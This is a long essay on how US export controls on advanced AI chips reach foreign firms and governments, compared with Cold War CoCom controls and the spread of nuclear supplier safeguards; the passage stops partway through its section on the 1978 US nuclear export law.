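# How unilateral compute governance spreads to other states through trade leverage

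## How a national rule on AI chips reaches other countries

Compute governance is the attempt to steer artificial intelligence by controlling the processing power, or compute, that AI systems need. The largest models use thousands of specialised chips in data centres. Any state can regulate the chips on its own soil, but the rules with the longest reach come from the United States, whose officials decide which buyers around the world may have the most advanced chips. Companies in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands follow those decisions, although no treaty obliges them to. Some governments have also written matching controls into their own law, a few under threat and others in return for chips, investment or lower tariffs.

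The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) that specify which goods, software and technology need a licence, and for which destinations and users. BIS regulates dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

Almost all of BIS's actions on AI have been security rules, which govern who may obtain chips or models. Safety rules govern how developers build, test and release models. The best-known are in the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers who train a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 calculations to assess and reduce its risks and report serious incidents. A state that controls the supply of chips could in principle attach either kind of rule to a sale, asking a buyer to keep the chips away from China or to test its models before release. American officials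 have mostly asked for security measures. It is an open question whether the same pressure could spread safety rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and older export controls are as relevant to that question as the recent trade in chips.

### Why chips are the point of control

Data, algorithms and finished models are hard to govern because anyone who has a copy can make another. Compute is easier to govern because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, as Ansari (2026) puts it in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Outsiders can notice the buildings and the large amounts of electricity that a big training run needs. Sellers can refuse to supply chips. Counting the operations in a training run gives regulators a rough measure of how capable the model is likely to be.

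Refusing to sell advanced chips works only if the buyer cannot get them elsewhere, and there are few suppliers. A handful of companies, led by Nvidia, design the processors that AI developers want. Most of them have their chips made by Taiwan's TSMC, which is well ahead of Samsung and other rival foundries (factories that make chips to other companies' designs). TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only firm that sells extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. American firms are strong in other parts of the supply chain, especially chip-design software and the machines that etch, coat and inspect silicon wafers.

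*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, gives the general form of the argument. World trade and finance run through networks, some of which have hubs that nearly all traffic must cross. A state with legal authority over a hub, and domestic institutions able to use that authority, can watch the traffic (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off (the "chokepoint effect"). The paper's main examples are bank messaging and the internet.

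Chips fit the argument, but the two narrowest chokepoints, TSMC's factories and ASML's machines, are outside the United States. The US government has direct authority over the design firms, the software and some of the tools. Much of American export law on chips is designed to use that partial authority to control what happens in Taiwan or the Netherlands.

Chipmaking may not stay concentrated in these hubs. Ansari estimates that the hardware needed to verify an AI treaty, such as meters built into chips, would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to spread widely. That is roughly as long as chipmaking is likely to stay concentrated enough for such hardware to be useful.

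### Which goods American law covers

Exporters must first determine whether the EAR covers an item and, if so, whether the particular sale needs a licence. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* addresses the first question and warns readers not to confuse it with the second. Many goods fall under the EAR but need no licence for most destinations.

Coverage under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) starts with goods inside the United States and goods of American origin anywhere in the world. An American chip in a Dubai warehouse is still subject to the EAR, even after a third resale.

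The de minimis rule also covers foreign-made goods that contain enough controlled American parts or software. The threshold is 25 per cent of the item's value for most destinations and 10 per cent for a few embargoed states, including Iran and North Korea. If a $10 million Japanese machine contains $2 million of controlled American parts, or 20 per cent of its value, the rule covers its sale to Iran but not to China. BIS has set the threshold at zero for some goods. These include a class of lithography equipment meant for advanced chip production, which is exempt from the zero threshold if the exporting country already controls the equipment itself.

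The foreign direct product rule goes further, because it can cover a good that contains no American parts. BIS can claim authority over a good if the factory that made it used specified American technology or software, or a machine that is itself the product of such technology. One such machine is enough if it is essential to production, and testing equipment counts.

The foreign direct product rule dates from 1959 and for sixty years dealt mainly with military goods and satellites. Since 2020 BIS has added versions for particular buyers and technologies, and there are now ten. BIS's *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024), a summary table, sorts them by American input, foreign output, and destination or user. The input test is broad in almost all the recent versions, so the limits have to come from the tests for output and for destination or user.

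| Version | Foreign product | Destination or buyer |
|---|---|---|
| National security | Only goods on the control list for national security reasons | China, Russia, Iran and other listed countries |
| Entity List, footnote 4 | Any product that passes the input test | Deals involving listed companies, mostly Chinese firms in AI and supercomputing |
| Advanced computing | Chips and computers above set performance levels, with related technology | Anywhere in the world |

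The Entity List in the middle row is the American list of foreign organisations to which exporters need a licence to send controlled goods. The government usually refuses these licences. Most entries restrict only goods that the EAR already covers, but a footnote beside a company's name extends the restrictions to foreign-made goods. In October 2023, BIS added two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, with this footnote (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*). After that, any foundry using American technology needed American permission to deliver these companies' chips.

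In September 2025, BIS tried to extend the list to every company at least half owned by listed firms. It suspended the change after a deal with China, and the suspension lasts until 9 November 2026 unless extended (BIS, 2025).

Once the EAR covers an item, whether it needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going and who will use it. Advanced chips need a licence to go to Macau or to any country in BIS's Group D:5, which contains the countries under an American arms embargo, including China. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (Wise, Leonard and Young, 2026) describes guidance of 31 May 2026 confirming that the requirement also applies to subsidiaries elsewhere if their parent company is based in one of these places, so chips sent to a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore or Frankfurt need a licence too. Officials review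 each application under a stated policy, which ranges from likely approval through case-by-case review to a presumption of denial.

### One chip, followed from design to sale

Suppose a British company designs an AI processor, TSMC makes it in Taiwan, and a cloud company in Shanghai wants to buy it. No American company is a party to the sale, and the chip never enters the United States.

The advanced computing version of the direct product rule gives BIS jurisdiction over this chip. TSMC's production line includes American etching and inspection machines, which is enough to meet the rule's input test. The British engineers almost certainly used American design software, which would also meet the test on its own. BIS could not rely on American origin, which the chip lacks, or on the de minimis rule, because the finished chip contains no American components.

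The output test depends on performance. BIS scores chips by total processing performance, or TPP, which is roughly the number of trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers. If the British chip does 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, its score is 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, about the same as Nvidia's H200 and well above the 4,800 at which the strictest category begins. The chip also meets the destination test, because this version covers the whole world. The EAR therefore applies.

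Under the current rules, a foundry such as TSMC that exports an advanced logic chip must presume that it is a data-centre AI chip, whatever the designer says about its performance, unless the designer has an approved status or the foundry can rebut the presumption in some other permitted way. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an interim rule in force since 19 November 2026 narrows those other ways, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. Caixin's *美国新规收紧中国芯片企业海外代工渠道 影响何如？* (2026) reported that several Chinese AI chip designers had until then still been using the Samsung and TSMC supply chains.

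The sale to Shanghai needs a licence. In January 2026 BIS moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, but its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) applies the change only to exports from the United States. A chip with the same performance shipped directly from Taiwan still faces a presumption of denial. To qualify for case-by-case review, the British company would have to ship its chips through the United States and have an American laboratory test them. It would also have to show that the chips were already on sale there, that shipments to China and Macau would stay within half of its American sales, and that no American customer would wait longer as a result. The rule therefore gives a foreign firm a reason to route its goods through American territory,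 where Washington has the most control.

Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the chip, the buyer and how the chip is used. If the chip in the example were a cheap controller for washing machines, the advanced computing rule would not apply, and BIS could not control the sale unless the buyer were on the Entity List with the relevant footnote. If the chip were the same but the buyer were a Malaysian data centre, the sale would still need a licence, because the November 2026 rule added Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries covered, citing the risk of diversion (passing goods on to forbidden buyers). If the data centre kept the chips and rented their output to the company in Shanghai, the same rule would require a licence above a total of 12 million TPP, or about 750 of these chips. BIS (2026) said the purpose was to stop buyers from getting round the export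 rules by remote access.

A Taiwanese company obeys the American rule because, although American inspectors cannot raid a factory in Hsinchu, the United States can fine the company's American business, prosecute its staff if they travel, and cut it off from American machines, spare parts and software, without which an advanced factory soon stops working. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate, incorporated in Ireland, agreed to pay $300 million for selling drives to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company that the 2020 version of the rule first targeted. The drives were ordinary commercial goods that needed no licence for most buyers, but the rule covered them because of the machines Seagate had used to make them.

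### The dispute over legality

International law limits when a state may regulate conduct abroad. The usual grounds are territory, the nationality of the people involved, and substantial effects at home. These grounds are weak for a US rule covering a sale between a British and a Chinese company of goods made in Taiwan. The United States relies instead on the protective principle, under which a state may regulate foreigners' conduct abroad when that conduct threatens its security or a few other basic interests. Spying and counterfeiting the state's currency are the standard examples.

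Critics accept that the principle covers missile parts, but they object to the Entity List versions. These don't limit the type of product, so selling old laptops or robot vacuum cleaners to a listed company can be an offence. Critics argue that BIS would have put these goods on its control list if they were dangerous. They make a similar complaint about the ownership rule suspended in 2025. It would cover a company half owned by fifty listed firms, none of which controls it, but not a company with one listed owner holding 49 per cent, even though the second is more likely to be used for smuggling.

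Washington suspended the ownership rule in return for China's easing its limits on exports of rare earth metals, which suggests to critics that the rule was a bargaining tool in a trade war. This matters legally because a World Trade Organization panel held in 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, that states have wide freedom to define their own security interests but must do so in good faith and may not relabel trade interests as security interests.

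A similar case can be made under American law. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, on which BIS relies, gives the president power over items "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States" and tells officials to keep unilateral controls limited. American courts try to read statutes so that they do not conflict with international law. On that reading, Congress did not authorise a rule covering most of the world's electronics.

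The government's defenders can point out that courts and tribunals rarely second-guess a state about its own security. Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, is sceptical that controls on AI hardware do much good but expects American courts to uphold export agencies' decisions, and notes that Congress deliberately drafted the 2018 act broadly. A federal appeals court read the act broadly in 2022, when a Chinese textile company challenged its place on the Entity List. Defenders can also say that limits on the product invite evasion, since a listed company can buy ordinary parts and put them to military use.

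The bargaining argument seems weaker than critics think. Governments often trade away security measures in arms control, and rare earths go into missiles and fighter jets. The complaint about unlimited products is stronger, but it hardly applies to the advanced computing rule, which defines its products by performance. That rule's worldwide scope is harder to defend, since a sale from Taiwan to Norway, for example, is unlikely to endanger American security unless the chips then go somewhere else.

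No court is likely to decide how far the rule can lawfully reach. The United States withdrew from the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice in the 1980s. It has also blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body, so a losing government can stall a ruling by filing an appeal that no one can hear. The trade agreements give foreign companies no right to sue in American courts. In practice, the rule reaches only as far as other states and firms will tolerate.

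### How a rule spreads, and how far

In *The International Diffusion of Liberalism* (2006), Beth Simmons, Frank Dobbin and Geoffrey Garrett set out political science's standard scheme for explaining how policies spread between states. They asked why so many governments had opened their markets and adopted democratic institutions within a few decades, and distinguished four mechanisms: coercion, competition, learning and emulation.

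Coercion can cover both threats and offers with conditions attached, such as a loan that requires reforms. For chips, it helps to call a threatened loss coercion and an offered gain inducement. Under competition, a government changes its policy because its rivals have changed theirs and it fears losing trade or investment. In export controls, this often works against Washington, because a country that keeps selling while others hold back gains their customers. Learning occurs when a government changes its mind about a policy after seeing how it worked elsewhere. Emulation is copying a policy without much evidence, because respected states have adopted it and it has come to look proper.

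A state's behavior after American pressure stops can indicate why it adopted chip controls. A state that learned the controls were wise would probably keep them, while one that gave in to a threat would probably drop them, or stop enforcing them, when it safely could.

Rules also spread to different degrees. At the first, foreign firms comply whatever their government thinks, as when TSMC refuses an order because it fears BIS. At the second, the foreign government cooperates. It may share customs records, let American officials check where chips have ended up, or investigate smugglers under its existing laws. At the third, the state passes and enforces its own law, which applies even to goods made without American parts or machines. Export-control specialists call this third degree alignment, which is unrelated to the alignment of AI systems with human aims. States do not have to go through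 these stages in order, and firms may comply for years while their government protests.

A simple condition describes when a government will go along. Let V be the value to it of access to American chips, markets or investment, C the cost of complying (lost sales, Chinese retaliation, anger at home), and B the value of its best alternative. It accepts when

V − C > B.

The trouble lies in B, because refusing does not always mean losing access. Suppose Washington carries out its threat with probability p, and the state then falls back on a substitute worth A, perhaps Chinese chips. Then B = (1 − p)V + pA, and the condition becomes

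C < p(V − A).

Suppose access to American chips is worth 10 to a state (V), its best alternative is worth 4 (A), and it sees an even chance that the threat is real (p = 0.5). It will then accept a cost of up to 3 to comply. If Chinese chips improve until A is 8, it will accept only 1. If A stays at 4 but the state comes to believe that Washington is bluffing and p falls to 0.1, it will accept only 0.6, though it needs the chips as much as before. An inducement worth G, given only to states that comply, raises the cost a state will accept by G, even when nobody believes the threat.

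Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, and governments have to weigh competing interests, since the company that loses its Chinese customers is rarely the one that gets the American chips. The condition is still useful as a guide to what to look for. It also has to hold every year, and a state that has already received its chips has less reason to keep policing them.

Five questions help compare cases as different as Cold War machine tools and AI data centres. Which rule spread? Was it a security rule or a safety rule? What leverage did the sender use? How deep did the rule go: firms, government cooperation or national law? Would the state have done the same anyway? A government with its own fears about China may have drafted a control before American officials raised the issue, so answering the last question requires evidence about timing and about what similar states did without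 pressure.

A reversal in American policy is a hard test of whether other countries will keep chip rules they adopted from the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for chips, in January 2025, announced in May that it would not enforce it, and removed most of it in November 2026. A country that had copied the rule into its own law would have had to decide whether it wanted the rule on its merits.

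## Cold War controls on trade with the Soviet bloc

For more than forty years the United States tried to get its allies to keep strategic goods from the Soviet Union. It threatened to cut off their aid, punished their companies and at other times relied on persuasion, so the Cold War allows a comparison of methods that the history of chip controls is too short to provide. Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, point out that conditions were easier then because the allies belonged to military pacts aimed at the Soviet Union and did at most a tenth of their trade with the Soviet bloc.

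### How CoCom worked

The allies coordinated their embargoes through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which began work in Paris in January 1950. It had seven members at first and fifteen by 1953, including West Germany and Japan. It had no founding treaty, and the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a research agency of the US Congress, doubted in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979) that the members had ever put their agreement in writing. They worked in secret, partly because some European governments would have had trouble defending the embargo at home. West German officials told OTA that CoCom would probably collapse if it became a formal organisation.

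CoCom kept one list for munitions, one for atomic energy and one for industrial goods with military uses, such as jet engines and computers. Hardly anyone objected to the first two. Most arguments were about the industrial list, especially the goods on it that members had agreed not to sell to communist countries without permission.

In the 1970s, a French company that wanted to sell an export-controlled computer to Poland had to apply to its own government. The government could take the request to CoCom's weekly meeting, where any member could block it. If the company had bought the computer under an American export licence, it also needed the US government's consent to resell it.

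Members granted most requests. In 1977 they turned down 31 out of 1,087, and the United States objected in 30 of the 31 cases. Up to half of the requests came from American companies, because they led the world in computers. Allied governments complained about delays, since American agencies often overran CoCom's 18-day deadline. Some foreign businessmen suspected the agencies of holding up competitors' sales on purpose.

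Each government enforced CoCom's decisions under its own law, and CoCom could not punish a member that ignored them. Over thirty years, members openly overrode CoCom's refusal to approve a sale only about a dozen times, by claiming a national interest. More often, a government simply did not submit a contentious sale to CoCom.

Soviet agents evaded the controls by stealing designs, bribing customs officials and setting up dummy companies. The US Defense Department estimated that these efforts cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 years between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. Lind and Mastanduno think the controls probably slowed the Soviet military somewhat, but that the Soviet economy's inability to absorb foreign technology mattered more.

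### Aid in return for an embargo

In CoCom's first years, American aid was the obvious source of leverage. Congress tied aid to the embargo in October 1951 with the Mutual Defense Assistance Control Act, usually called the Battle Act after its sponsor, Representative Laurie Battle. The act required an American official to draw up a list of goods to embargo. If a country that received aid knowingly let a listed item go to the Soviet bloc, the United States had to end all military, economic and financial aid to it. The president could make an exception if ending aid would clearly harm American security, but had to explain each one to Congress. He could not make exceptions for shipments of arms or atomic materials.

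No country ever lost its aid under the act. In August 1953, for example, President Eisenhower used the exception to continue aid to Britain, France, West Germany and Norway. OTA could not tell whether the allies took the threat of losing aid seriously enough to limit their sales to the Soviet bloc or realized that the US government would always find a reason to continue aid. The government also published the details of the sales it had excused, and OTA suggested that the prospect of publicity, a milder form of pressure, may have deterred some sellers.

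OTA believed that American economic leverage created CoCom and held it together in its early years, but OTA's own figures raise some doubt about that.

| Year | US aid to Western Europe ($ billion) | Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe ($ billion) | Items on CoCom's embargo list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 6.3 | 1.8 | 86 (November) |
| 1951 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 270 (November) |
| 1952 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 285 (January) |
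| 1954 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 265 (March), 170 (August) |

The length of the list did not follow the amount of aid. The list tripled between 1949 and 1951 while aid fell by more than half, and in 1954 members cut the list by more than a third, although they were getting slightly more aid than in 1952. The Korean War fits the dates better, since it began in June 1950 and the fighting stopped in July 1953. The Battle Act came too late to explain the growth of the list, which had nearly reached its peak within weeks of President Truman signing the act. The comparison with aid is rough, however, because more of the aid was military after 1950, and frightened governments may have valued a dollar of it more highly.

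Michael Mastanduno, who co-wrote the 2025 article, had reached a similar view from diplomatic records in *Trade as a strategic weapon* (1988). In 1950 some officials in the Commerce and Defense departments wanted to coerce the allies if talks failed. The State Department opposed this, and its view became policy. The Korean War then made the allies more willing to restrict trade. After the war, Britain pressed for much shorter lists, and in 1954 the members cut the three parts of the industrial list from 474 items to 252. The United States moved towards its allies' rules by shortening its own list until it was close to the new CoCom list, and in exchange the allies tacitly agreed to better enforcement.

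Fear of the Soviet Union made some governments wary of controls. Norway, Denmark and Belgium, which Germany had occupied a few years earlier and which lay within reach of a Soviet attack, were especially worried that economic warfare would be dangerous.

### The Siberian gas pipeline

By the 1980s the United States had little aid to withhold, but it still controlled technology that European companies used. Several had contracts to supply compressors for a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe, and the compressors needed rotors patented by the American company General Electric. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan banned American companies from selling oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union, which stopped General Electric from supplying the rotors. The Congressional Research Service (1982) noted that one European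 firm, Alsthom of France, could make them under licence.

In June 1982 Reagan closed that route by extending the ban to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that made equipment under American licences. The order worked much as the foreign direct product rule does for chips today.

European governments refused to accept US controls on companies in their countries. The parent of the West German supplier AEG-Kanis was already in financial trouble and faced possible bankruptcy without its $265 million contract. Italy announced that it would honour its contracts, and the French government ordered the French subsidiary of Dresser Industries, an American company, to go on making and shipping compressors. The Commerce Department responded by denying export privileges to companies in France, Italy, West Germany and Britain. The companies had to disobey either Washington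 or their own governments, which could enforce their orders more easily.

In *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (1982), a Dutch court ordered Sensor, a Dutch company with an American owner, to deliver seismic equipment bound for the Soviet Union, which it had refused to do because of the US ban. The court held that the protective principle did not cover the foreign-policy aims behind the ban.

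Reagan withdrew the sanctions in November 1982, in return for little more than an agreement to study East–West trade together. Lind and Mastanduno conclude that the embargo had almost no effect on the Soviet Union and turned allies into adversaries. Margaret Thatcher, usually one of Reagan's closest supporters, said Britain had been "deeply wounded by a friend."

Some Americans thought at the time that Washington should have kept the sanctions. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Standing Firm on the Pipeline* (1982) argued that the Soviet economy was extremely vulnerable to Western sanctions and that Europe was making itself dependent on Soviet energy. The first point may have been right, but it assumed European participation, which the order made less likely. Looking back on the episode, *Transatlantic Sanctions Policy* (2019), from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy,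 lists general failings in sanctions policy, including unclear goals, disagreement within the government and unwillingness to bear the costs. Europeans could easily see the last of these, because the United States kept selling grain to the Soviet Union while asking them to give up industrial contracts.

The cost of complying was high, and the threat was not very credible. Washington could penalise individual companies, but it could not cut four major allies off from US technology without seriously harming NATO and American exporters.

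### Toshiba and Kongsberg

The next dispute was about a rule the allies had already accepted. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company just over half owned by Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines that could shape very quiet submarine propellers. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms manufacturer, supplied the computers and software. CoCom's rules prohibited the sale, and the sellers falsified the export documents. According to Lind and Mastanduno, Toshiba had turned down earlier Soviet approaches but changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment.

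When the sale became public in 1987, the US Senate voted 92 to 5 for an amendment banning most Toshiba imports. The Christian Science Monitor reported that such sanctions could cost Toshiba up to $4 billion a year in sales. The Reagan administration opposed mandatory sanctions. One of its papers, now in the CIA's files, warned that they would invite retaliation and make other governments less willing to cooperate on export controls.

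In July 1987 Japan's trade minister promised more inspections and a doubling of the export-control staff from 40 to 80, the Los Angeles Times (1987) reported. By September Japan had raised criminal penalties and extended the time limit for prosecution, according to a White House statement (Reagan Library, 1987). Norway passed a comprehensive export-control law in December. Congress did not enact sanctions until August 1988, and they were much narrower than the Senate had planned. For three years, they banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company, and American government purchases from their parent companies. Both countries had changed their laws before the sanctions took effect, so the prospect of losing the American market must have mattered more than the punishment.

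The penalties in Japan were light. The Tokyo District Court (1988) fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, about $16,000 at the time, and gave two employees suspended prison sentences. It applied the law as it stood before the 1987 revision. The larger change was in administration. Nearly three years after the scandal, a study published by the US National Academies found that the Japanese government appeared committed to far more rigorous enforcement than ever before.

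Japan and Norway might not have acted without American pressure. Both had their own reasons to dislike quieter Soviet submarines, and Norway's coast lies close to the Soviet northern fleet. But Japan had kept CoCom's list in its regulations for decades while assigning few staff to it, and the Soviet threat did not change in the summer of 1987 as sharply as Japan's policy did. The French sales also suggest that American pressure mattered. Toshiba's lawyers complained that Kongsberg was the only European company Congress had singled out for selling strategic equipment.

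### When allies followed

*Economic Containment*, Mastanduno's history of CoCom, distinguishes economic warfare, which meant withholding anything that would strengthen the Soviet economy, from a strategic embargo, which covered only goods of real military value. The United States at times wanted economic warfare, but its allies supported that only for a few years around the Korean War. They accepted a strategic embargo for decades.

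Mastanduno thought the narrower embargo depended heavily on American leadership as well as on a shared threat. Washington had to hold its own exporters to the rules, run the licensing system competently and avoid interfering in trade between allies. CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when Washington largely did these things. During the détente of the 1970s the United States asked for more and more exceptions, and others followed. In one case the Nixon administration let an American company sell precision grinding machines that probably improved Soviet missile guidance. A French official later excused the milling-machine sales that had tempted Toshiba, partly on the grounds that détente had been "in vogue".

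Shared fear explains why the lists grew and shrank in the early 1950s better than threats do. It also helps explain why CoCom outlived American aid. NATO relied on better weapons to offset larger Soviet forces, so its members had their own military reason to protect their technological lead. But fear cannot explain why Japan doubled its control staff in 1987. The threat to Toshiba's American sales is a better explanation. Threats failed over the pipeline, where Washington tried to impose an embargo that its allies had considered and rejected. They seem to have worked best at making governments enforce a rule they already accepted.

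Three cases are too few to settle this, and the allies' bargaining power may have mattered as much as their opinion of the rule. Japan depended on the United States for its defence and for a large part of its exports, and Norway was a small country acting alone. France, West Germany, Italy and Britain were stronger and resisted together.

OTA's 1979 interviews suggest a further motive. West German officials feared that without CoCom the Japanese would be less careful about what they sold to Eastern Europe. Japan could cite the list to refuse a Chinese or Soviet request without giving offence. Governments may accept a limit on their own companies if it also binds their competitors, and CoCom gave them some assurance of that without any American threat.

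### From CoCom to the Wassenaar Arrangement

CoCom's members disbanded it on 31 March 1994, after the Soviet Union had broken up and they had started trying to open high-technology trade with Russia. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996 and now has 42 members, including Russia and Ukraine but not China. The arrangement has no official target, although most members at first had countries such as Iran and North Korea in mind.

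CoCom required unanimity, so a single objection could block the sale of a listed item. Under Wassenaar, each government decides on its own exports, but changing the shared lists requires unanimity, which lets any one member block a new control. Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, for example, are on the Wassenaar list, yet no member has to refuse to sell them to any particular country.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made agreement much harder. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) reported that in 2023 Wassenaar and two other export-control groups that include Russia still had trouble agreeing even on meeting statements and chairs. Lind and Mastanduno write that Russia has obstructed updates to the control lists and used information exchanges to gather intelligence. This is a serious problem for chip controls because a list that members cannot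 update soon falls behind the technology.

Governments have responded by acting outside the arrangement. In 2024 several members adopted their own controls on critical technologies, according to *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. In September of that year BIS introduced controls on quantum computers, some chipmaking equipment and the technology for the newest transistors. To encourage other countries to adopt equivalent controls, it exempted many exports to those that had done so. In January 2024 American and European officials had also discussed excluding Russia from Wassenaar or carrying on without it.

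Some specialists want to go further and build a new CoCom among the advanced democracies. Kevin Wolf and Emily Weinstein, two American export-control experts, argue that the coordinated sanctions on Russia after 2022 showed it could be done. Lind and Mastanduno disagree. They argue that a formal body would give members common rules and timetables, but would also force them to choose openly between the United States and China, a far larger trading partner than the Soviet Union ever was. They expect that some countries, perhaps including South Korea, would decline to join, and that Washington would then be tempted to sanction its own allies, as it did over the pipeline.

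## How a nuclear export condition in American law became a shared rule

Unlike CoCom, which restricted trade with a small group of communist states, nuclear suppliers wanted to sell reactors and fuel almost everywhere without helping a buyer build a bomb. In the 1970s the United States and a few others began to insist on full-scope safeguards, which meant a country could buy nuclear goods only if it let international inspectors into all its nuclear facilities, including any it had built itself. Congress made this a condition of American exports in 1978, but the main suppliers did not adopt it as a group until 1992. The reasons for the delay matter to chip policy because many proposals for an international AI agency are modeled on the nuclear system.

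### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty left open

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) came into force in 1970 and recognises five nuclear-weapon states. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect all their peaceful nuclear activities. The inspectors check each country's accounts of its uranium and plutonium to see that none has gone missing.

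Article III.2 of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows members to supply nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making or processing it, to a state without nuclear weapons only if IAEA safeguards apply to the material involved. The treaty does not list the equipment or make the sale depend on inspection of the buyer's other facilities. This second omission doesn't matter when the buyer belongs to the treaty, because it has already accepted inspection of all its nuclear facilities. But a country outside the treaty could buy a reactor, open it to inspectors, and run a second one of its own without them. Running the imported reactor would give its engineers experience and leave more of its own uranium for the uninspected one.

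In 1974 a committee of exporters under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger published a Trigger List covering equipment, so called because the export of any item on it triggers safeguards. According to Strulak (1993), in *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, exporters selling to non-members had to obtain a promise that the buyer would not use the goods for a nuclear explosion, secure inspection of the goods and of material made with them, and ensure that any resale carried the same conditions. The rules did not cover the buyer's other facilities. France, a major exporter, had not joined the treaty and so took no part in the committee.

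### India's test and the first suppliers' guidelines

On 18 May 1974 India set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion. India had used a research reactor from Canada that was not under safeguards, partly because the two countries had agreed to the sale before the IAEA existed. The US government responded by inviting Britain, France, West Germany, Canada, Japan and the Soviet Union to talks in London, which became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The Soviet Union was a member from the start, so the group could not serve as a Western embargo the way CoCom did.

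Several governments wanted the group to require full-scope safeguards. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025), which draws on British archives, reports that in July 1975 British officials thought four of the seven governments supported the condition and two more would go along if France did. France refused. It objected to tying exports to a treaty it considered discriminatory, and its officials said they did not want a CoCom for nuclear technology. Britain suggested an indirect alternative called "contamination", under which any facility that handled inspected material would become open to inspection. The Americans doubted France would accept this, but hoped it would look bad enough to make a compromise attractive.

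No compromise emerged on this point. The guidelines that fifteen governments published through the IAEA in February 1978 required safeguards on the exported items, physical protection of nuclear material, and restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. The two routes to bomb material are enrichment, which concentrates the fissile part of uranium, and reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used fuel.

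France and West Germany had commercial reasons to resist American pressure to restrict their nuclear exports. Sarkar (2019), in *U.S. Policy to Curb West European Nuclear Exports, 1974-1978*, reports that France's share of nuclear plant exports to the non-communist world rose from 5.5 per cent in 1965–69 to 18 per cent in 1975–79, and West Germany's from 7.5 to 20 per cent. American officials had more success with France because they had something to offer it in return, while they had little to offer West Germany. France agreed to cancel a reprocessing plant for Pakistan. West Germany kept its 1975 contract to supply Brazil with reactors and with enrichment and reprocessing technology, despite objections from two American presidents.

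After 1977 the full group did not meet for more than thirteen years. Strulak, a Polish diplomat who chaired its 1992 meeting, blamed the commercial interests of suppliers that did not want stricter conditions. Stewart gives more weight to French policy and to President Carter's decision to pursue limits on reprocessing in other forums. The accounts are compatible, since French policy protected French exports.

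### The American condition

Congress acted unilaterally in March 1978 by passing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act. The U.S. Code's *Additional export criterion and procedures* bars continued exports of nuclear material, reactors and sensitive technology to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the IAEA safeguards all its peaceful nuclear activities. The act also directed the president to renegotiate existing nuclear agreements and to persuade other suppliers to adopt the same policy. Canada had introduced the condition in 1976, and Australia and Sweden in 1977, but the United States was the biggest supplier, and other countries' reactors contained its technology.

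Krause's *German Nuclear Export Policy and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2005) attributes the act's power to companies' use of American technology, licences or fuel. Companies that used them could hardly sell enrichment or reprocessing plants any more, and the West German government never again encouraged such sales outside the Western world. The method resembles the foreign direct product rule for chips. The act seems to have worked on a few dangerous technologies, but it did not persuade West Germany to require full-scope safeguards, which took another twelve years.

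The United States also made exceptions to its own rules. Under the act, nuclear exports to the European atomic energy community, Euratom, would stop unless it agreed to renegotiate its agreement with the United States, but presidents extended Euratom's exemption year after year, much as Eisenhower had used the exceptions in the Battle Act.

India was a harder test of the condition. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply fuel for the reactors at Tarapur, near Bombay. India opened Tarapur to inspectors but kept several other facilities closed to them. In 1980 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ruled that the full-scope condition, which required inspections at all of a buyer's nuclear facilities, applied to two pending fuel shipments. It passed the applications to President Carter, who approved them. In July 1982 the Reagan administration proposed that France take over the fuel supply,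 India's foreign minister told the upper house of parliament (Rajya Sabha 1982). The plan kept Tarapur under inspection and avoided a dispute between the United States and India, but it also meant that the United States had helped a buyer find a supplier that did not require full-scope inspections.

### What the condition cost and gained

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits government programmes for Congress, looked for lost sales three years after the act. GAO's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act Of 1978 Should Be Selectively Modified* (1981) gives the American share of the reactor capacity exported to the non-communist world:

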